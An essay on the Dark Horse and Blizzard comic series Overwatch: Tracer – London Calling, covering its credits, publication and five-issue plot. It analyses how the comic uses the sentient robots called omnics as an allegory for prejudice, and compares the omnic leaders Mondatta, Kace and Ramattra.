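# Overwatch: Tracer – London Calling, a comic about prejudice against sentient robots

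## The comic, its makers and its story

*Overwatch: Tracer – London Calling* is a five-issue comic series that Dark Horse Comics and the game company Blizzard Entertainment published in 2020 and 2021. It is set in the world of Overwatch, Blizzard's online team shooter, and follows one of the game's heroes, a time-jumping former pilot called Tracer, in a future London. The omnics, sentient robots who lack the basic rights humans have, live beneath the city. Tracer befriends an omnic named Iggy over a shared love of punk and rock records, and the friendship draws her into a dispute among London's omnics about how to deal with humans.

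### Publication and credits

Mariko Tamaki wrote the series and Babs Tarr drew it. Tamaki had won an Eisner Award, one of the main prizes in American comics, and Tarr was best known for *Batgirl* and *Motor Crush*. In its listing for the first issue, Dark Horse Comics (2020) credits Tarr with the pencils and inks, Rachael Cohen with the colours and Deron Bennett with the lettering. Bengal, an artist on some of the earlier Overwatch comics, drew the regular covers.

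Sources differ on the smaller contributions. The review site But Why Tho? also credits Heather Danforth with art and Hunter Clark with layouts on issue 1, and the bookseller Blackwell's lists both as contributors to the collected edition. The Video Game Library's catalogue entry *OVERWATCH* (2025) credits the lettering of issue 3 to the studio Comicraft instead of Bennett. A PhilSTAR Life report, *Tracer returns in Overwatch comic series 'London Calling'* (2020), names Jillian Tamaki as a co-creator, but this is probably a mistake because the published credits do not include her.

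The series appeared first online, for free. Dark Horse released the 23-page opening issue on 14 September 2020 and announced that the comic would be available in more than 13 languages on its digital store and the Overwatch website. Issue 2 followed in October and issue 3 on 30 November. Issue 5 came out on 24 February 2021, a date also listed in the comics database Comic Vine. The first print issue reached shops on 2 December 2020, eleven weeks after its digital release. The rest followed monthly, at $3.99 each, until the last on 7 April 2021, six weeks after its digital release. PREVIEWSworld's *Dark Horse Announces Two Essential Companions to the Overwatch Universe* (2021) scheduled a 112-page hardcover for comic shops on 15 September 2021 and bookstores on 28 September.

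Blizzard also used the launch to bring people into the game. Players who won nine matches earned a comic-book costume for Tracer (Reiner, 2020, *Overwatch's Next Event Is Based On A Comic Book*).

### Why Blizzard told this story in a comic

When Overwatch came out in May 2016, it had no story mode. Two teams fight over a map, and their matches don't advance a plot. Michael Chu, then a senior designer on the game, said this was because multiplayer shooters don't usually have a linear story. Blizzard instead told the characters' history through animated shorts, comics, fictional news reports and biographies on its website. Between April 2016 and April 2018, it published 16 free digital comics, each a self-contained episode. *London Calling*, by contrast, was a serial that readers could buy in print, as Blizzard Watch's *Try to catch up with Tracer in a new Overwatch comic series* (2020) pointed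 out.

The sequel, Overwatch 2, was supposed to bring the story into the game, but it got only one set of story missions, in 2023. Kotaku later reported that Blizzard had abandoned the project after poor sales and trouble in development, and that short stories and introductions for new heroes had told most of the story since. By the start of March 2026, Blizzard had dropped the number from the title (Van Aken, 2026, *The Next Chapter Of Overwatch*). A comic like this one therefore matters more than a tie-in usually does, because for long stretches the story advanced nowhere else.

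Three members of the Overwatch team told PhilSTAR Life in October 2020 what they wanted from the series. Chloe Fraboni, the lead editor for creative development, described omnics as still "demanding equality and an end to discrimination against their kind", but she most liked the question of what makes a hero. She said the Overwatch universe is full of super-powered fighters and also of people with a quieter kind of bravery. Arnold Tsang, the character art director, said Tracer was the first character the team ever created, and they wanted to show her life between the end of Overwatch and the events of Overwatch 2. Jeff Chamberlain, the creative director, hoped that readers would "feel inspired by its message", but did not say what the message was. None of the three compared omnics to any real group of people in that interview.

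### The history behind the plot

The comic assumes a good deal of earlier history, which Blizzard had scattered over several years of shorts, comics and web pages.

The word "omnic" now means a robot with free will and intelligence. About nine in ten omnics have a humanoid body, according to the Overwatch Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of the game. Omnics originally came from omniums, automated factories that the Omnica Corporation installed on every continent. Blizzard outlined what went wrong in a fictional news report, *Overwatch is Back*. The factories never delivered the growth the company had promised, investigators found fraud, and the authorities dissolved Omnica and shut the omniums down. Then the omniums restarted themselves and began the Omnic Crisis, a war in which they sent robot armies against humanity. The omniums made no demands, and no country could permanently disable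 even one. The United Nations secretly assembled a small international team, Overwatch, which ended the war by destroying the system that commanded the robots.

Blizzard has since filled in much of the detail. Overwatch Wiki's *Omnic Crisis* pieces together an account, largely from material newer than the comic, in which an artificial intelligence called Anubis started the war and controlled the robots. A lone sentient robot, Aurora, then gave her life to pass her sentience on to all the others. Readers in 2020 didn't need this history to follow *London Calling*, but they did need to know that omnics had minds of their own, that many humans still associated them with the war, and that nobody could build new omnics of the common humanoid kind. Iggy states this last point in issue 3, and it makes every death in the story a permanent loss to the population.

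The comic's street scenes take place in King's Row, a wealthy part of London with cobbled streets. Most of the city's omnics live beneath it in the Underworld, a "dense, claustrophobic city-beneath-the-city" according to the official description in Overwatch Wiki's *King's Row*. The Underworld depends on a failing power system called the grid, and the need for spare parts starts the plot.

Two omnic groups matter to the story. The Shambali are a religious order whose leader, Tekhartha Mondatta, teaches that humans and omnics are one. Null Sector is an armed movement that fights for a better future for omnics. The groups had met some years before the comic begins, in the King's Row Uprising. Null Sector seized the district on the eve of a peace accord. It held Mondatta, the mayor of London and a hundred other hostages in a power plant, as Blizzard's *Revisiting the Past* recounts. The British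 government forbade Overwatch to intervene, and hundreds of people had died by the 28th day. Overwatch's commander, Jack Morrison, sent in four agents anyway, including Tracer on her first mission.

Blizzard had invented the Uprising in 2017. In PlayStation Blog's *Exploring the Origins of Overwatch Uprising*, the game's lead writer called it a chance to explain why King's Row, a place players already knew, "is the way it is". In *London Calling*, an omnic's best argument against Tracer is that she fought omnics the first time she came to King's Row to fight, during the Uprising.

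The public learned that Overwatch had a covert division, Blackwatch, which had carried out assassinations, kidnappings and torture. An explosion then destroyed the Swiss headquarters during a fight between the two commanders, and the United Nations closed the organisation down. The Petras Act made further Overwatch activity illegal. *London Calling* begins five years later.

Tracer's real name is Lena Oxton. Blizzard's *Traces of Tracer*, a short history of the character, tells how she became unstuck in time while testing a teleporting fighter jet and vanished for months. Winston, a genetically engineered gorilla who was a scientist for Overwatch, built her the chronal accelerator, which keeps her in the present and lets her dart forward or rewind her own last few moments. After the Petras Act, she turned down a desk job in the Royal Air Force, moved back to London with her girlfriend, Emily,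 and fought small crimes without permission. The comic *Reflections* introduced readers to Emily in 2016 and established that Tracer is a lesbian, as Gayming Magazine's *Out Overwatch hero Tracer heeds the call in new comic 'London Calling'* (2020) notes.

### The five issues

The Overwatch Wiki has the fullest account of the plot, and its editors identify the issue each event comes from. Publishers' summaries and readers' posts agree with it on the main events, with a few differences.

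In issue 1, Tracer is restless in her quiet life. She chases and catches Iggy, an omnic who tried to steal a machine part because the vendor refuses to sell to omnics. They talk about music, and Iggy takes Tracer down to the Underworld to play old records. Tracer sees how the omnics live there and promises to help repair the grid.

Issue 2 introduces Kace, an omnic gang leader who distrusts humans and wants Iggy to stop dealing with one. When the power fails again, he leads his followers out to steal the parts they need. Tracer brings Iggy a regulator, but the grid also needs a transformer. Mondatta, in London to speak for peace, asks to meet Tracer and tells her that courage will soon be necessary, according to *London Calling #2 released*, a reader's summary on Blizzard's forum. His rally that night also appears in "Alive", an animated short from April 2016. In both versions, Tracer fights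 the assassin Widowmaker on the rooftops and dodges a bullet, which kills Mondatta behind her. The comic adds that Iggy, who has followed Tracer up to the roofs, sees this and goes back down to tell the other omnics that Tracer moved out of the way.

Issue 3 deals with the aftermath. Tracer blames herself, and Emily tries to talk her out of it. Kace tells the Underworld that it is time to strike back, and Iggy, now bitter, starts to agree with him. Omnics and human allies protest together in King's Row until police special forces fire a sonic cannon, which kills Iggy's friend Lady. After the funeral, Kace reproaches Tracer over the Uprising and orders her out of the Underworld. The issue ends on a cliffhanger when her accelerator fails on the way home (The Game Haus, 2020). In Dark Horse's advance summary, Kace also orders an attack on a London monument. Neither the wiki nor The Game Haus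 mentions one, and the publisher may have been working from an earlier plan.

In issue 4 a friend patches up the accelerator. Kace holds another rally and warns that humans are about to invade. A sniper's bullet grazes his face, and he tells the crowd to hunt for the assassin. But Iggy has seen the shooter and recognises one of Kace's followers. Kace staged the attack to frighten the Underworld into obeying him. When Iggy confronts him, he takes her prisoner. Tracer arrives with Lizzy, another of Iggy's omnic friends, and finds one of Kace's men holding Iggy over a long drop. Meanwhile, police are mobilising to enter the Underworld.

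Issue 5 opens with Tracer catching Iggy as she falls. They begin leading omnics who want no part in a war out of the Underworld, while Kace's followers round up everyone they can find and force them to fight. Kace plans to let human forces in and then blow up the grid; he regards any omnics still inside who have not joined him as an acceptable sacrifice. Winston arrives to help Tracer hold off the gunmen. Iggy could escape but stays and broadcasts an appeal to Kace's followers to fight "for omnics, not against humans". They drop their weapons, but Kace fires at Iggy himself, and Tracer jumps in front of the bullet.

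This time Tracer cannot rewind the injury, because her accelerator is faulty. Surgeons operate for eight hours while omnics keep vigil and play "Lust for Life", the Iggy Pop song that first drew Iggy to human music. A week later Tracer has recovered. Winston has repaired the grid and the accelerator, and he suspects that Kace, who has escaped, has ties to Null Sector. According to the wiki, Iggy tells Tracer about the vigil in these last pages, but *London Calling - Thoughts of the full series*, a reader's post on Blizzard's forum, complains that Iggy never appears again after the shooting.

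Blizzard returned to the Underworld in 2023, in the game itself. In the story, about a year after Mondatta's death, Null Sector attacks King's Row to wipe out the omnics who live below it, including Iggy. A re-formed Overwatch defends them.

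## How the comic shows prejudice, and whether robots can stand for a minority

In the first act of discrimination in *London Calling*, a vendor refuses to sell Iggy a modulator she needs because she is an omnic, so she steals it. Charles Hartford, who reviewed issue 1 for But Why Tho?, wrote that the theft "wasn't about crime as much as survival". Most of the hardship in the series is similarly ordinary. Omnics can't buy what they need, their lights go out, the newspapers are against them, and the police treat them even worse.

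### Shops, blackouts and police

It is unclear whether the vendor was obeying a law. According to the Overwatch Wiki's article on Kace, which summarises issue 2, UK law forbids anyone to sell omnics the parts that the grid needs. Hartford mentions no law. He wrote that most Londoners "won't trade" with omnics, which sounds like a custom with exceptions. The wiki's article on Iggy mentions only a vendor who refused. Both accounts could be right if a ban covers parts for the power system and shopkeepers choose not to sell omnics other goods. The legal detail is so specific that a wiki editor probably took it from the dialogue of issue 2, but it is one line in a fan-written summary, and nothing in the accounts of issue 1 supports it.

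The British state is to blame for keeping the Underworld in the dark if there is a ban, and the neighbours are if there isn't. The omnics are in much the same position either way, because they need a human to shop for them. Tracer, for example, can get a regulator when Iggy can't. Big Comic Page (2020) describes the omnics of issue 1 as "second-class" citizens who can't get the basic supplies they need to survive.

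Other Overwatch material makes the omnics' situation look worse. In Blizzard's official description of King's Row, which the Overwatch Wiki reproduces, omnic labourers built much of modern Britain and still lack the basic rights that humans have. Blizzard Watch's *Know Your Lore* (2017) adds that omnics did the work humans didn't want and got neither rights nor citizenship for it. Overwatch Wiki's *United Kingdom* also lists mandatory registration and describes omnics as in effect a labour caste. Those two details come from game news of 2017 and 2020, not from the comic. At Blizzard's 2014 fan convention, presenters apparently described the Underworld as a city that omnics had built for themselves before the war. It may have started as a settlement and become a ghetto, but no source explains how.

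In Issue 2, British newspapers and broadcasters have focused on omnic crime since the King's Row Uprising. They treat even petty theft, presumably including Iggy's theft of a modulator, as a possible first step towards another war. Emily remembers that humans and omnics were building a home together seven years earlier, and says that now "every article I read is like state propaganda".

The worst violence comes in issue 3, when omnics and humans protest together and police special forces fire a sonic weapon into the crowd. Officers who feared only omnics would have had a reason to hold back, because humans were in the crowd too, but these officers seem to regard those humans as part of the same threat.

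Accounts of how Lady dies don't quite agree. In The Game Haus' *Overwatch’s Third Tracer Comic Released* (2020), the shot into the crowd kills her. The wiki's editors write that the pulse hit her at point-blank range, in the chaos after Kace yelled to destroy the machine. In the forum thread *London Calling - Thoughts of the full series*, the first poster describes Lady warning that they have to move the crowd, then running at the weapon alone and protecting nobody. Depending on the account, she is a victim of indiscriminate force or sacrifices herself for an unclear purpose. The police look bad in both versions, but readers who can't work out why Lady died will find it harder to be angry about her death.

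Tamaki shows little of the people who discriminate against omnics. GeekTyrant's *TRACER-LONDON CALLING PART 1 Feels Like An Insignificant Piece To Overwatch* complained that issue 1 taught readers nothing about how or why omnics are oppressed. That is a little unfair about the "how", since the issue shows a refused sale and a failing power supply, which is a fair amount for so short a comic. But the complaint about the "why" holds for the whole series, because the vendor, the reporters and a police sergeant all act on prejudice without explaining it. Another player in the forum thread argued that if Tamaki wanted to show how intense the hatred was, she never did so from the humans' side. The sergeant sends officers towards the Underworld in issue 4, but the police do not appear in issue 5.

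### Getting readers to care about a robot

Tamaki takes it as given that omnics have minds. Blizzard's description of issue 1, quoted on the Overwatch Wiki, calls them "sentient, intelligent robots" and then describes their demand for equality. The question had seemed more open in 2016, when Blizzard Watch's *Overwatch Robots with Soul* asked whether a robot could have a soul and whether artificial intelligences should have rights or a vote, and guessed that the game would never answer. Tamaki writes about how people treat persons who happen to be robots, and doesn't address how anyone could tell that a machine is sentient. Iggy's taste in records would be poor evidence of sentience, but it persuades readers because Blizzard has already told them she has a mind.

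Telling readers that a character is sentient doesn't make them care about her. Blizzard had faced this problem years before, according to the Overwatch Wiki's summary of *Forging Worlds*, a book about the company's art. The team came up with omnics only after creating Zenyatta, a robot monk, as a playable hero and wondering whether there were others like him. The artist Laurel Austin then painted a magazine cover of a little girl grieving over her robot nanny, who had been gunned down. That picture shaped much of the later history. The team still needed players to feel something for omnics in general, so they tried to make them relatable. Artists gave individual omnics personalities that showed in their clothes and relationships, so that they seemed to be trying to relate to humanity.

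Iggy follows this pattern closely, with records in place of the nanny's little girl. Her favourite bands are the Stooges, the Ramones and the Beatles. She first heard human music in a laboratory where she worked, when a technician played her "Lust for Life". She passed her enthusiasm on to two omnic co-workers, Lizzy and Lady, who later shared her rooms in the Underworld. In issue 4, Lizzy remembers meeting Iggy. Lizzy had been "traded" to the testing division just after the war, when she wasn't sure what being an omnic meant. Iggy felt the music first and then gave it to her, and "it was the idea of who we could be". This is the comic's best scene on the subject. "Traded" is a word for equipment, and Lizzy uses it of herself in passing, while talking about something she loved.

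The three friends also disagree with each other. After Mondatta's murder, Iggy blames humans in general. Lady points out that Iggy doesn't know who fired the shot, and that it certainly wasn't Tracer. Readers who watch omnics argue like this are unlikely to keep thinking of them as a single mass. The reviewer for Big Comic Page called Tracer's time with the omnics the joy of issue 1, though they found little else new in it.

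Tamaki also uses punk to give Tracer, a human, and Iggy, an omnic, something in common. Jacob Cordas, reviewing issue 1 for the site Comics Bookcase, called punk "a cultural unifier" that brought different lower-class groups together in rebellion. He thought it did the same for Tracer and Iggy and also proved the omnics' humanity, writing "Only the realest like The Clash". The idea is attractive because punk belongs to neither side of the quarrel between humans and omnics, and already stands for people whom respectable society would rather not see.

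The comic's use of punk is also a little thin. Michael Chu set the game about 60 years in the future, so these records are roughly a century old, and neither Tracer nor Iggy has any connection to the scene that produced them. Cordas thought the choice of bands was too obvious and wanted X-Ray Spex, whose singer, Poly Styrene, was a mixed-race woman. In Bleeding Cool's *4 Thoughts On Overwatch*, James Hepplewhite, a former punk-zine writer, suggested that the band's album *Germfree Adolescents* would have made a better title.

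A harder problem is that Iggy earns the reader's sympathy by liking what humans like. She isn't sure that omnic music counts as music. But an omnic's claim to decent treatment shouldn't depend on liking human music. Tamaki seems aware of this. In issue 2, Iggy says that some omnics fear they will lose themselves if they take up human culture, but that she doesn't think her own tastes require her to stop being an omnic. Her answer only addresses omnics who share those tastes. Only a funeral in the comic makes a comparable case for omnics on their own terms.

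### Lady's death and a people that cannot grow

Tracer and Iggy carry Lady back to the Underworld, where she dies. At the funeral, Iggy draws on Mondatta's teaching that all are one: "When an omnic dies, the whole of us are that much smaller." To keep Lady with them, the mourners graft a piece of her metal onto the body of someone who was close to her. The idea of relatability works better here than it does with the records, because readers can understand the grief without explanation even though no human could take part in the custom.

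Afterwards, Iggy tries to explain to Tracer why the loss is different for omnics. New humans are born as others die, but nobody can build new omnics of the common humanoid kind, so those who die are never replaced. "We are all we have", she says. The number of humanoid omnics can't rise, and over any long period it will fall.

Iggy's point is about omnics as a group. It isn't convincing as a claim about individuals, because a human friend of Iggy's would have been just as irreplaceable as Lady was. But a human population that loses a thousand people can recover its numbers within a few years, while the loss of a thousand omnics permanently reduces theirs. A rate of violence that a human minority could survive for centuries, though with terrible suffering, would eventually leave no humanoid omnics. So the police in King's Row are doing something more serious than they may realise, even if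 they think of Lady's death as a single accident.

Iggy's argument depends on omnic death being final, since otherwise a shooting would only mean expensive repairs. The comic gives little reason why death should be final. In *She could have saved Mondatta. But she didn't*, a thread on Blizzard's forum about issue 2, one player wondered why nobody could recover Mondatta's memories from his memory banks, since the bullet had hit him in the chest. The player added that this might be asking too much "from a bad allegory". Elsewhere in Overwatch, omnics can replace broken parts but don't come back once someone has killed them. When a human hero asks Zenyatta the same question, he replies that "replacement parts have yet to be found for a soul", which confirms the rule but doesn't explain it.

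People can draw opposite lessons from omnic deaths. Iggy is bitter toward humans in issue 3, but by issue 5 she is telling Kace's followers that violence has already killed too many omnics and that another war will kill more. Blizzard later gave a similar thought to Ramattra, the leader of Null Sector, who joined the game in 2022. He describes his race as "only a single generation", dying too quickly, and concludes that coexistence with humans has failed.

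The number of omnics only goes down. No human minority is in this position, because minorities have children, and bigots often complain that they have too many. The argument that omnics are irreplaceable is moving and mostly sound within the story, but it is also where omnics least resemble any real group of people.

### Whether the allegory works

A minority allegory is meant to get readers to apply their judgement of an invented group to real ones. Readers of *London Calling* did so without much prompting. The player who opened the thread about Mondatta's death wrote "Omnic Lives Matter" in a post defending Tracer. The comic makes this easy. Even a reader who knows nothing about Overwatch can follow the story from a refused sale to a dead protester and understand the moral, which is a merit in a free comic aimed at players of a shooter. Hepplewhite wrote that "Tracer, being a decent human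 being, won't stand for this", and thought the issue caught the game's inclusive tone exactly.

Dari Bazile made the most developed case against the allegory in a 2019 article for Phenixx Gaming, before the comic came out. Bazile had two main objections to the way Overwatch used omnics to talk about racism.

One of Bazile's objections was that the game's world has no racism among humans. Bazile could not see why anyone would put more effort into the rights of robots than into those of other people when real-world racism was probably getting worse. Bazile conceded that using robots might let the team avoid messier subjects, but didn't think much of the result. The comic doesn't answer this objection. The clearest example is Tracer, whose relationship with Emily makes no difference to how anyone treats her. One player discussing the finished series called this "great escapism" but still thought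 it a missed chance. The same player pointed out that Tamaki, who is of mixed Japanese and Jewish descent, has written about racism from her own experience and often writes about young people with marginalised identities. Tamaki gave Tracer and Iggy a record collection in common when she could have given them a shared experience of exclusion. The player thought using robots as stand-ins for victims of bigotry was "enormously dumb" in any case, but blamed Blizzard rather than Tamaki.

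Bazile's other, more fundamental objection was that racists in the real world are wrong about the people they fear, while humans in Overwatch fear robots because robots killed enormous numbers of people and orphaned 30 million children. The attacks were sudden and had no stated reason. In the game's present, Russia was fighting a second Omnic Crisis and a giant omnic kept attacking South Korea. Bazile argued that a race invented to stand for the oppressed shouldn't have a history that leaves readers thinking the racists might have a point.

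The mismatch arose because Blizzard's artists put anti-omnic graffiti on the walls of King's Row before anyone had properly worked out the backstory. The developers made up that history as they went along, and what they later supplied to explain the bigotry happened to be a robot war, the Omnic Crisis.

The obvious reply to Bazile is that Iggy and her neighbours are being blamed for a war they never chose. What Blizzard had published by 2020 supports this reply fairly well, but not conclusively. As Bazile complained, the robots in Blizzard's account attacked without demands or ideology. But the restarted factories had turned to building military robots, and *Know Your Lore* describes these as the force that made war on humanity. *Overwatch Robots with Soul* likewise separates the Bastions, combat machines that made up most of the rebel army and that Overwatch almost completely destroyed,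 from omnics who had lived in close contact with humans before the war. On that evidence, most of the survivors had probably killed nobody, though some household robots may have joined the attack.

The stronger version of the reply rests on material that came out after the comic, mainly the novel *Sojourn* and the animated series *Genesis*. According to the Overwatch Wiki's summaries, household robots did join the war, which began in Lagos when omnics attacked their owners. But Anubis was controlling them, and they could not refuse until Aurora gave them wills of their own. Some then laid down their arms, some turned on Anubis, and some chose to keep fighting for it, so even in this version not every omnic is innocent. Another later book, *Declassified*, put the human dead at more than a billion, whereas Bazile had written of thousands to millions. Blizzard had thus made the omnics less guilty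 and the fear of them easier to understand at about the same time. Someone reading issue 1 in September 2020 could not have known about either change.

In any case, the omnics' innocence answers only half of the objection. Bazile also argued that the war could happen again, and that this gives the characters a good reason to be wary. A robot that did nothing wrong last time may still be dangerous if something else can take control of it. *Mission Statement*, a digital comic Blizzard published before *London Calling*, established that god programs, powerful AIs such as Anubis, can take control of otherwise independent omnics. No ethnic or religious group has ever posed this kind of risk. Bazile is right that the comparison fails on this point, whoever started the war.

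The danger doesn't justify the treatment that Tamaki shows. Keeping a transformer out of the Underworld protects no one from a hijacked robot, and neither does firing a sonic weapon at a protest where humans and omnics stand together. People worried about another Anubis would want to know which god programs were still running, and might want the omnics' help in finding out. The vendor and the police punish omnics in ways unrelated to the threat, and real prejudice often works this way too, including when it starts from a real event.

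For a Londoner, the Uprising may matter more than the Omnic Crisis. It had happened only about seven years earlier and killed hundreds of people in the same streets, and nobody can blame it on mind control. Null Sector's fighters chose it in response to Britain's treatment of omnics, and according to *Know Your Lore* they had the silent support of much of the omnic population. The vendor in issue 1 doesn't ask whether Iggy was involved, and nothing in the accounts of the comic suggests that Iggy was.

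## Three omnic answers to prejudice: Mondatta, Kace and Iggy

London's omnics mostly agree that humans treat them badly, but they disagree about how to respond. Mondatta preaches coexistence, while Kace wants to fight. Iggy starts out close to Mondatta's view, sides with Kace after Mondatta's murder, and eventually forms her own position.

### Mondatta's peace and Kace's blackout

Mondatta makes a religious case against prejudice. His monks, the Shambali, believe that omnics are the spiritual equals of humans and want to heal the damage of the Omnic Crisis, according to BreezeWiki, a mirror of the Overwatch Wiki. If humans and omnics are one, a war between them harms both. Millions of people embraced the monks' message, and many omnics counted on the Shambali to get them better treatment.

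Mondatta doesn't pretend that humans and omnics are alike. Before the rally in issue 2, Tracer notices that his hosts have served him food, which she finds rude. A player in *She could have saved Mondatta. But she didn't* quotes his reply, that it is "a common human oversight" and "one of the small things that divides us". He attributes the meal to ignorance rather than contempt, which is generous and probably correct.

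The rally suggests that Mondatta's approach was making progress. Iggy is overjoyed to see so many humans and omnics together, including omnics she never expected to come. Widowmaker then kills Mondatta, but the murder is weaker evidence against his teaching than Kace claims. Widowmaker works for Talon, a terrorist organisation that brainwashed her, and nothing suggests that anyone in King's Row sent her. The better objection is that Mondatta never says how long omnics should wait. His approach depends on humans changing their minds, and the humans who command the police show no sign of doing so.

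Kace's best argument is about electricity. When Iggy tells him that Tracer has promised to get parts for the grid, he asks what she brought that day. "Human music. How will that help us in the next blackout?" He has a point, because Tracer had brought an Iggy Pop record. According to the Overwatch Wiki, the power then fails. A regulator arrives the next day, but it isn't enough. Even that may have come from Winston, who sends Tracer a package under the name "S. Paceape", a joke that Gayming Magazine's *Overwatch hero Tracer and her girlfriend take the spotlight in London Calling* (2020) pointed out to fans. The settlement is relying on one outlawed former agent and her friend's parcels, so its omnics might reasonably prefer to steal a transformer.

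Kace draws a much broader conclusion from this. "Omnics fight for the whole," he tells Iggy. "Humans fight only for themselves." According to The Game Haus (2020), he believes that no human will ever help an omnic. Tracer is already helping, so that is false, but it is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that individual humans help omnics while the law and the police work against them. When Kace warns in issue 4 that humans are about to invade the Underworld, a police sergeant is indeed sending officers there.

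### How Iggy changes her mind

After the murder, Iggy says that "they" killed Mondatta. When Lizzy asks who did, Iggy answers, "A human, Lizzy, a human." She judges a whole people by one person's crime, as the newspapers do with omnics.

Players found Iggy's anger at Tracer even harder to accept because Tracer hadn't known that Mondatta was behind her. One player defended the scene by connecting it to Kace's line about fighting for the whole. On this reading, an omnic would have taken the bullet for Mondatta and would find it irrational that Tracer didn't. Another player was sceptical, since the omnics in the comic work hard to stay alive and plainly value their own lives. That is a good objection to the idea that omnics really are so selfless, but Iggy could believe they are even if it isn't true, especially on the night her leader died.

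Two things bring Iggy back. She catches Kace staging an attempt on his own life, and later, while leading omnics out of the Underworld, she is surprised to find that Tracer isn't angry with her. Lizzy's attempt to comfort her gives her the idea of saving the Underworld instead of abandoning it, and she then broadcasts to Kace's followers.

The speech is more combative than a plea for peace. "I'm not asking you to stop fighting," she says, in the text reproduced on the Overwatch Wiki. She repeats Mondatta's teaching and admits that it is sometimes hard to believe. She says humans "need to step up" and that some are doing so. To her, revolution means "recognising the past and working together to make the future better". She still thinks omnics have something to fight for, but she rejects the idea that hurting humans would achieve it.

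She doesn't say what stepping up would involve. She could have demanded the right to buy a transformer, or an inquiry into Lady's death. It's hard to blame her when she is talking to gunmen who are about to blow up the power supply, but nobody makes those demands afterwards either.

### Trust, violence and human music

In issue 5, Tracer jumps in front of a bullet for an omnic and is wounded. This is Tamaki's most direct reply to Kace, who said humans fight only for themselves, and it also reverses the rooftop scene. In the game, Tracer tells another hero, Genji, that she could have saved Mondatta and that the world might have been better off if she had died in his place. She seems to have partly accepted Iggy's accusation.

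Still, one hero's sacrifice is weak evidence of how a shopkeeper or a police sergeant will behave. The protest in issue 3 is better evidence, because the humans in that crowd had no powers and stood beside omnics anyway. But the protest also supports Kace's position, since the police fired despite the humans' presence. An omnic could reasonably conclude that some humans deserve trust and that the British state does not, and Iggy comes close to saying this in the speech.

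Kace and Iggy both appeal to "the whole" in their views on violence, but they mean different things by it. Kace means a cause that its members serve, and he can sacrifice some of them to win, which leads to the plan to blow up the grid. Iggy means the members themselves, as her words at Lady's funeral showed. Her view fits the omnics, who can't replace their dead.

Kace tells his followers that the explosion will knock out the humans' defences and that a backup generator will cover the omnics' immediate needs. He dismisses the fears of some followers and calls omnics who refuse to join him traitors. He had won support by asking who would keep the lights on, but he now plans to put them out. Tracer remarks that his followers may once have believed he would not go as far as killing omnics.

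This is a convincing case against Kace's war, but it doesn't rule out every kind of force. Stealing a transformer is far less extreme than blowing up a power system with people underneath it, and Tamaki skips most of the options in between, such as a strike or armed guards at the tunnel entrances. Some omnics at Kace's rally say they should concentrate on repairing the grid. This is probably the most sensible suggestion anyone makes, but the story doesn't pursue it.

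The quarrel over music is less heated. Kace disliked Iggy for her interest in human culture even before Mondatta's death. The fear that omnics might lose themselves in that culture deserves more respect than it gets. Omnics have been sentient for only about a generation, and they could easily adopt human music and never find out what they would have made themselves. Iggy doubts that omnic music is music at all, which lends the fear some support.

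Yet Iggy still takes part in omnic culture, despite her records. She speaks at Lady's funeral, where the mourners practise a custom that did not come from humans. Kace talks about what omnics are, but he spends much of the story imitating Mondatta. He styles himself as a religious figure, and a reader's summary in *London Calling #2 released* describes him in a red robe. When Iggy exposes him, she tells him that he wants to be like Mondatta but is no leader.

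### An ending that leaves Kace's complaint standing

Kace's staged shooting is reason enough for omnics not to follow him, but it doesn't make him wrong about the blackouts or the police. His grievance was real, and he hardly needed the lie, because the police were preparing to enter the Underworld when he invented an attack on its leader. One player in the *London Calling* forum thread also thought the mysterious sniper was unnecessary, but because much of the omnic audience already didn't believe Kace.

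Once Kace is exposed, Tamaki no longer has to answer his argument. Several players asked what happened to the police, who never reach the Underworld. If they had arrived, Iggy would have had to persuade armed humans as well as armed omnics, and readers would have learned whether any humans would accept her appeal to work together.

The grid story ends in much the same way, with Winston mentioning in the last pages that he has fixed it. A player compared this to reading all the *Harry Potter* books and having a friend recount the last one. The larger problem is that Winston works outside the law, so even the happy ending doesn't show human society doing its part. No law changes, so if it is illegal to sell omnics parts for the grid, it will still be illegal the next time something breaks, and Kace's question in issue 2 about the next blackout will still apply.

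Tamaki may not have had much choice, since Blizzard was unlikely to let a tie-in comic end discrimination in King's Row. But she could have shown an omnic repairing the grid, or Iggy making a demand of the mayor, without changing anything in the game.

Iggy's disappearance is harder to excuse. Her broadcast is the only time anyone in the story wins a political argument by persuasion. Kace's own followers turn on him after he shoots, but the story then follows Tracer to hospital. The player who opened the thread complained that the shooting cuts off Iggy's leadership and reduces her to Tracer's "motivation to take a bullet for an omnic". Another asked why the story made Tracer a martyr when Iggy was already sorry.

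They are right about the effect, although Iggy appears briefly at the end, according to the wiki. Omnics hold a vigil for Tracer after she is wounded, much as they had sympathized with Kace over a wound he faked. Both times the crowd gathers around someone who has been shot, and Iggy, who talked the omnics out of a war, gets less attention. Dark Horse Comics had advertised the issue as Tracer stopping Kace and helping Iggy "escape from his clutches", which gives Iggy less credit than the issue does. Tracer is the title character, so readers could expect her to do the rescuing, but that fits awkwardly with a story about omnics deciding their own future.

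### Ramattra and the story planned for 2027

Ramattra, the leader of Null Sector, makes a stronger case for Kace's position than Kace does, because he tried Mondatta's approach first and has a clearer aim. According to *Ramattra*, Blizzard's official biography of the character, he was built to command troops in the Omnic Crisis and later became a Shambali monk, studying under Mondatta for years. The monks told him to be patient, but he saw omnics dying and nobody acting, so he left and began protecting omnics from human abuse. The Overwatch Wiki quotes a speech in which he says, "We can find our own place, and we must," and interprets the implied goal as an omnic nation.

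He also had a way to fight humans without losing irreplaceable omnic lives. Before the King's Row Uprising, he restarted an old omnium and produced a horde of mindless robots, assuring his allies that these, unlike omnics, were expendable. This later addition to the story weakens Kace's reproach that Tracer had fought to kill omnics, because much of what she destroyed in the Uprising would have been these robots.

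According to Blizzard's biography, the London omnics Ramattra meant to free denounced Null Sector. This conflicts with Blizzard Watch's 2017 account, which described silent support among omnics. Perhaps omnics denounced the group in public but supported it in private, or Blizzard changed the story. Mondatta also condemned the attack. One of Ramattra's three co-founders had died, and the other two left him.

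When Null Sector returned with a worldwide invasion, Ramattra told omnics, "This is not war, this is liberation." Meanwhile, his forces were planting mind-control devices on omnic civilians. The 2023 story missions didn't explain why, and PC Gamer's *Overwatch 2's long awaited story missions are delicious junk food for diehard* criticized the omission. Kace had forced omnics to fight at gunpoint, and Ramattra took away their ability to refuse. Both claim to act for all omnics while treating them as a resource to be used.

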